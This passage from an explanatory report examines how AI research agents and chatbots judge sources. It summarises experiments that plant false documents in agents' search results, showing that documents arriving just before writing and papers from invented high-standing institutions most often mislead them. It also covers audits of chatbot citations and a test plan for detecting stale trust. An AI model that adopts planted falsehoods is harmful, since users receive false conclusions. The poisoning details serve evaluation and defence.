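A publisher that an AI system wrongly marks down may lose readers and never learn why, because the decision happens inside someone else's software. The publisher may also have done nothing to cause the mistake. When Thelwall gave the three models the full text of 34,070 valid articles, they wrongly described 55 as retracted, and errors in the articles did not seem to be the reason. The rate is low, but it would amount to about 1,600 in a million articles.

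A publisher can appeal usefully only if it knows the grounds for the restriction, so the operator should be able to show which claims it judged false, the evidence it used and the date of each check. A person or checker not involved in the original verdicts should then review them. Suppose the system restricted a source after eight errors in 40 checks, and the review finds that three of the eight claims were true. That leaves five errors, below the six needed for confirmation, so the operator should lift the restriction and restore any conclusions the system withdrew because of it.

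Appeals can bias a source's record in its favor, because publishers contest the verdicts that hurt them and keep quiet about errors the checker missed. A reviewer can correct for this by rechecking a random sample of the claims the system logged as true. Large publishers can also afford to appeal more often than small ones, so the operator should review every severe restriction after a fixed period, whether or not the publisher has appealed.

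## Testing how well a system judges its evidence

Researchers test how AI systems handle bad sources in two main ways. In a controlled insertion, they add a false document to the material a system can find, and compare the system's answers with and without it. If nothing else differs, the document caused any change in the answers. But the researchers chose the document, so the result doesn't show how often users would encounter a similar one. In an audit, they ask questions of a product that people already use and examine its answers and sources. An audit shows what answers users get but rarely explains them, because the company controls the search index, the model and the settings, and may change any of them during the audit.

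### One false document among real ones

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents that search in many steps and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a language model invent a specific false conclusion and write documents to support it. One task was about how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a setting added to a chemistry program in 2024 solves this problem automatically, and that 92% of research groups in the field already used it.

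Each document came from an invented institution of high, medium or low standing and took the form of a paper, news article, blog or social media post. There were five institutions at each level, so each task had up to 60 documents, with 5,933 across all tasks.

The researchers ran two openly available agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. They counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion, but not those that only mentioned or refuted it. No report endorsed it without the false documents, but 54.7% did on average when there was one. Adding more false documents made little difference (61.0% with three and 58.3% with five).

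The models were able to recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, each working alone, all judged it false. Three of those models later ran the agents, and during long research tasks they often accepted falsehoods they had rejected when checking was their only job. Because the documents were selected this way, the models' perfect score on them doesn't measure how good they are at checking in general, but it does rule out the explanation that the falsehoods were too hard to catch.

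The next table shows what made the agents more likely to adopt the false conclusion. These runs used up to three false documents, and the figures are averages over the six combinations of agent and model.

| What the researchers varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| When the documents appeared | First search 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Form of the document | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
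| Standing of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |

Timing had by far the largest effect. When the documents arrived with the last search, the agent did no further research that might have contradicted them. A system that checks sources carefully only at the start would be open to the same failure, so it needs another check between the last search and the writing. The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered, which suggests that moving a doubtful page down the list gives little protection if the agent still reads it.

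Zhu and colleagues also separated finding a false document from believing it:

adoption = share of tasks where the agent found a false document × share of those where it adopted the conclusion

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker found a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76% of those, or 55% of all tasks. With Qwen3.5, it found one in 98% of tasks but adopted its conclusion in only 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. The version with Intern-S1-Pro was much worse at judging what it read, and the totals are close only because its searches turned up fewer of the false documents.

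Google's commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, had the same weakness. The researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the false documents as files and left the search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The institution's standing affected it far more than the other agents. It adopted the conclusion in 54% of reports when the standing was high and 8% when it was low, but this offers little protection because anyone can invent an impressive institution.

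Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat everything retrieved as unverified until reliable evidence supports it. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37% to 57% |
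| Checking agent after the research | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

The two defences together worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination gave 62%, worse than the instruction alone (57%) or the checking agent alone (58%). The checking agent searched the same pool of documents as the original agent, so it could find the false ones again and take them as confirmation. An owner should therefore test a checking agent with the false documents still in the pool it searches.

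### An invented web

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, replaced the real web with four artificial ones, each with its own websites, articles and established facts. In the main runs, 43% of the websites had low credibility by design. They also removed any question that a strong model could answer without searching. They then ran 5,870 trials under normal conditions and 5,870 with one detailed false article at the top of the first search results.

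| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article on top | Tool calls per question, normal | Tool calls per question, false article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

A tool call here means searching or opening an article. Two smaller models rarely searched and got almost every question wrong in both conditions.

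The models could search without limit, and the accurate articles were still available, but they searched barely more when the false article was present and remained confident in their wrong answers. People who tried a sample of the questions got 98% right under normal conditions and 93% with the false article, so careful readers could still find the truth. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

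Shah and Ozgur attribute the collapse to the article's position at the top. But their main comparison is between a false article in first place and no false article, which doesn't separate the effect of the position from that of the article. Zhu and colleagues varied the position and found almost no effect. Position may still matter for a model like GPT-4o, which made only about one tool call per question and so had little chance of seeing anything else.

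### What live assistants cite

Early audits tested whether AI search tools could name their sources correctly. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from news articles, and the tools failed to identify the source in 60% of cases, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Later that year, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union led a larger audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, with public media organisations in 18 countries. MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time* reports that 81% of answers had some error and 45% had a significant problem. Sourcing was the biggest weakness, and TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* adds that the links often didn't match the sources the chatbots named.

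An answer can also match its sources perfectly even when the sources are bad. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the credibility of the sources separately from whether they supported the answer. They gave four assistants 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. Each claim was worded in six ways, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it. The researchers then looked up each cited website in a database of media ratings, and had a language model check whether the cited pages supported each factual statement in the answers.

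| Assistant | Cited sources rated credible | Cited sources rated non-credible | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Statements supported by a cited source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |

GPT-5's results look very different in the second and third columns. Only one source in 50 was non-credible, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. Perplexity cited about six per conversation, which accounts for part of its advantage. Counting conversations is closer to what a user experiences, but a single bad link among 20 may not have influenced the answer.

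Qwen Chat seldom cited non-credible sources, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer rested on them. An average over all its answers would hide this reliance.

GPT-5 switched automatically to a slower mode with more reasoning in 58 of 600 conversations. In those conversations, 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% in the others. This is only weak evidence that more reasoning helps, because the sample is small and the questions that triggered the slower mode may have had better sources available.

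The ratings apply to whole websites, so the audit measured credibility rather than reliability. It also left out websites that the database hadn't rated, which would include new fake sites.

### Errors that come from the wrong source

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an audit that traced chatbots' wrong answers to their causes. Over 14 days in February 2026, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day reports by six regional BBC News services and put them to six chatbots. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it had answered from a related source with different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer.

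One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Mistakes like this can damage the wrong source's record, so a verification agent that marks the answer as an error has to note which source supplied the figure before it lowers any score.

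Citation counts alone can make a lack of access look like undeserved distrust. In the audit, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages and has threatened legal action against some of them, so a chatbot may omit the BBC because it isn't allowed to read it.

In a further test, the researchers slipped a false detail into each question. Gemini 3 Pro pointed it out 80% of the time but gave the correct answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 noticed 59% of the false details but answered 70% of the questions correctly, because its search often found the right facts anyway. GPT-5 answered 19% correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the audit, reports that the weakest model accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment,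 recognising a falsehood and keeping it out of the answer were separate skills, so a test should score both.

Each of these audits tested systems at a single point in time. For an analysis published in August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing its own fact checks of them. Several models gave false information both times, so publishing a correction online was not enough to fix their answers.

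For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive political topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed policy changes. Where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several chatbots gave one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. Some answers also changed from one day to the next, which a single-day audit could have missed.

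### Partisan sites before an election

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits of sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political groups. NewsGuard's analysts published one through Politico on September 25. They asked seven chatbots election questions connected with 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source.

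The rate was highest for ChatGPT (70.8%) and lowest for Grok (29.2%), with Copilot, Perplexity, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in between. If the 168 answers were divided equally, each chatbot gave only 24, so ChatGPT's rate represents 17 answers (95% confidence interval 51% to 85%) and Grok's represents seven (15% to 49%). ChatGPT and Grok probably do differ, but the audit is too small to rank the other five.

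The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period, so the gap may reflect the supply of articles rather than a preference in the chatbots.

NewsGuard built the questions around sites it had already chosen, so the 48.2% figure doesn't measure how often voters' questions lead to partisan sites. A partisan site can publish accurate articles, and the audit didn't count how many of the cited claims were false. The audit's firmest result is that the chatbots almost never told readers who was behind a site. NewsGuard has an interest in this result because it sells source ratings that would supply that information.

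Some of the sites were new. The Alaska Independent, which belongs to a left-leaning network, had registered its web address on May 30, less than four months before the audit appeared. A system could look up registration dates automatically and treat such sites as new sources.

NPR ran a similar test in October. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up a network of these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. All 16 stories published by one of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, were about the same candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in that district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed this candidate first and cited the Beacon. Counting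 the people covered in the site's articles would have exposed it, even if every story was accurate.

The sources a system relies on can also change during an audit. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post test of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide that one man controls. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude relied on established non-profit voter guides in the first round but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. A company that had tested Claude once and approved its sources would have missed the change.

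Chatbots look much better in tests of well-known falsehoods. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that six chatbots were more likely than four search engines to challenge false stories in the August test of foreign propaganda by NPR and NewsGuard. The web has plenty of evidence against a false story that fact-checkers have covered, but very little against a new local site with a plausible name. A good score on known falsehoods is therefore a poor guide to how a system will handle a new source.

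The wording of the questions also affects the results. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that some of its chatbot audits mix innocent questions with leading ones and with requests from users who want to spread a falsehood. Critics have objected that this provokes errors, and NewsGuard replies that real users ask all three kinds of question. Both points are fair if the auditor reports the results for each kind separately. A single average depends on the mix, and nobody knows how often real users ask each kind.

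### A test plan for a system's owner

None of the tests in this section makes a document source less reliable partway through. The inserted documents come from sources new to the system, and the audits don't control what websites publish. Ye's set-shifting test did change which tools worked, but the broken tools returned a failure message. To measure stale trust in documents, an owner needs a test in which a source first earns the system's trust and then gets worse without notice.

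The system's owner can build a test from facts with known answers, such as archived official figures, or from an invented world like Shah and Ozgur's. A program writes documents for each source, makes a chosen share of the claims false and releases the documents in date order. The test should include several kinds of source, because a system that handles a sudden drop in accuracy well may miss a slow one.

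| Test source | What happens | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Stays at 95% | Keeps its trust |
| Sudden drop | Falls from 95% to 80% after 200 claims | Lowers its trust soon afterwards |
| Slow decline | Slips from 95% to 80% over 400 claims | Lowers its trust, though later |
| One bad subject | Falls to 80% on health only | Lowers its trust on health only |
| Surprising | Stays at 95%, but many true claims contradict what the model learned in training | Keeps its trust |
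| Recovering | Falls to 80%, then returns to 95% | Lowers its trust and later restores it |
| Copier | Stays at 95%, but starts to copy another source | Stops counting the two as independent |

The owner should run the complete system, including its search, memory and language model, and score the answers it writes, because a trust score in a database may be correct and still have no effect on those answers.

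**Stale trust.** The owner counts how many of a source's false claims the system repeats as fact, before and after the source becomes less accurate. Suppose 20 sources drop from 95% to 80% accuracy after 200 claims each. Before the drop they make 200 false claims, and the system repeats 80 of them, or 40%. Over the next 400 claims per source they make 1,600 false claims, and the system repeats 600, or 37.5%. The system has hardly become more careful, although the sources now make errors four times as often. It helps to record separately whether the system found each false claim and whether it believed the claim, as Zhu and colleagues did. Some of the false claims should arrive just before the system writes its answer, because their agents were most easily misled then.

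**Undeserved distrust.** The owner measures the share of relevant true claims that the system uses from the steady source and from the surprising one, early and late in the test. If the share falls from 90% to 70% for the surprising source but stays at 90% for the steady one, the system is distrusting the source because its claims are surprising. The owner should first confirm that the system could open the pages. Otherwise the owner could mistake a lack of access for distrust, as one could with the BBC's missing citations. This measure should be reported with the one for stale trust, because a system that ignored every source would never repeat a false claim and would therefore score well on stale trust.

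**Detection delay** is the number of checks between the change and the alarm. It varies a lot by chance, so a single run gives a poor estimate. If the delays have a standard deviation of 25 checks, the average of ten runs is typically off by 8 checks and the average of 100 runs by 2.5. The average should also include runs that end without an alarm. Suppose each run continues for 200 checks after the change, and 60 of 100 runs raise an alarm after 30 checks on average, while the other 40 never do. Reporting an average delay of 30 checks would be misleading, because the 40 missed changes each went undetected for at least 200 checks, which makes the average over all 100 runs at least 98.

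The owner should compare delays only between systems with the same rate of false alarms. False alarms are rare, so measuring their rate takes a long test. At one per 2,600 checks, 100 steady sources with 520 checks each would produce about 20 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate. The program already has a record of which claims are true, so most of the testing can run without people. But the owner should also run the system with its real verification agent, because that agent's mistakes lengthen the delay.

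**Source diversity.** The owner prepares three versions of each question, one with five independent pages, one with five exact copies of a single page, and one with five rewordings of that page. Accuracy may be the same in all three, as in Yu, Kim and Kim's experiment with AI text, but the system's confidence should differ. In the earlier example of five pages from sources that are right 80% of the time, confidence should be close to 99.9% with the independent pages and 80% with the copies or rewordings. The owner can also compare the system's estimate of the number of separate origins with the true number, which is five for the independent pages and one for the copies or rewordings.

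The owner also needs a regular audit, because a test in an artificial world can't reveal which real websites the system will rely on next month. The owner can ask the system a fixed set of questions every week, scoring neutral and leading wordings separately. For each answer, the owner records the cited sites, how long each has existed and who runs it. Some questions should concern facts that are about to change or false claims that fact-checkers are about to correct, to show how long the system takes to catch up.

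An audit with more questions can detect smaller changes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the share of answers with a bad source has doubled from 10% to 20%, the owner needs about 200 answers in each round. With 24 answers, the expected number with a bad source would rise only from about two to about five, which could easily be chance. The owner can run smaller weekly rounds and combine a month of them, but would then notice a change later. The results of Podqi's shopping test changed considerably within a single month, so combining rounds over a much longer period would probably mix quite different conditions.
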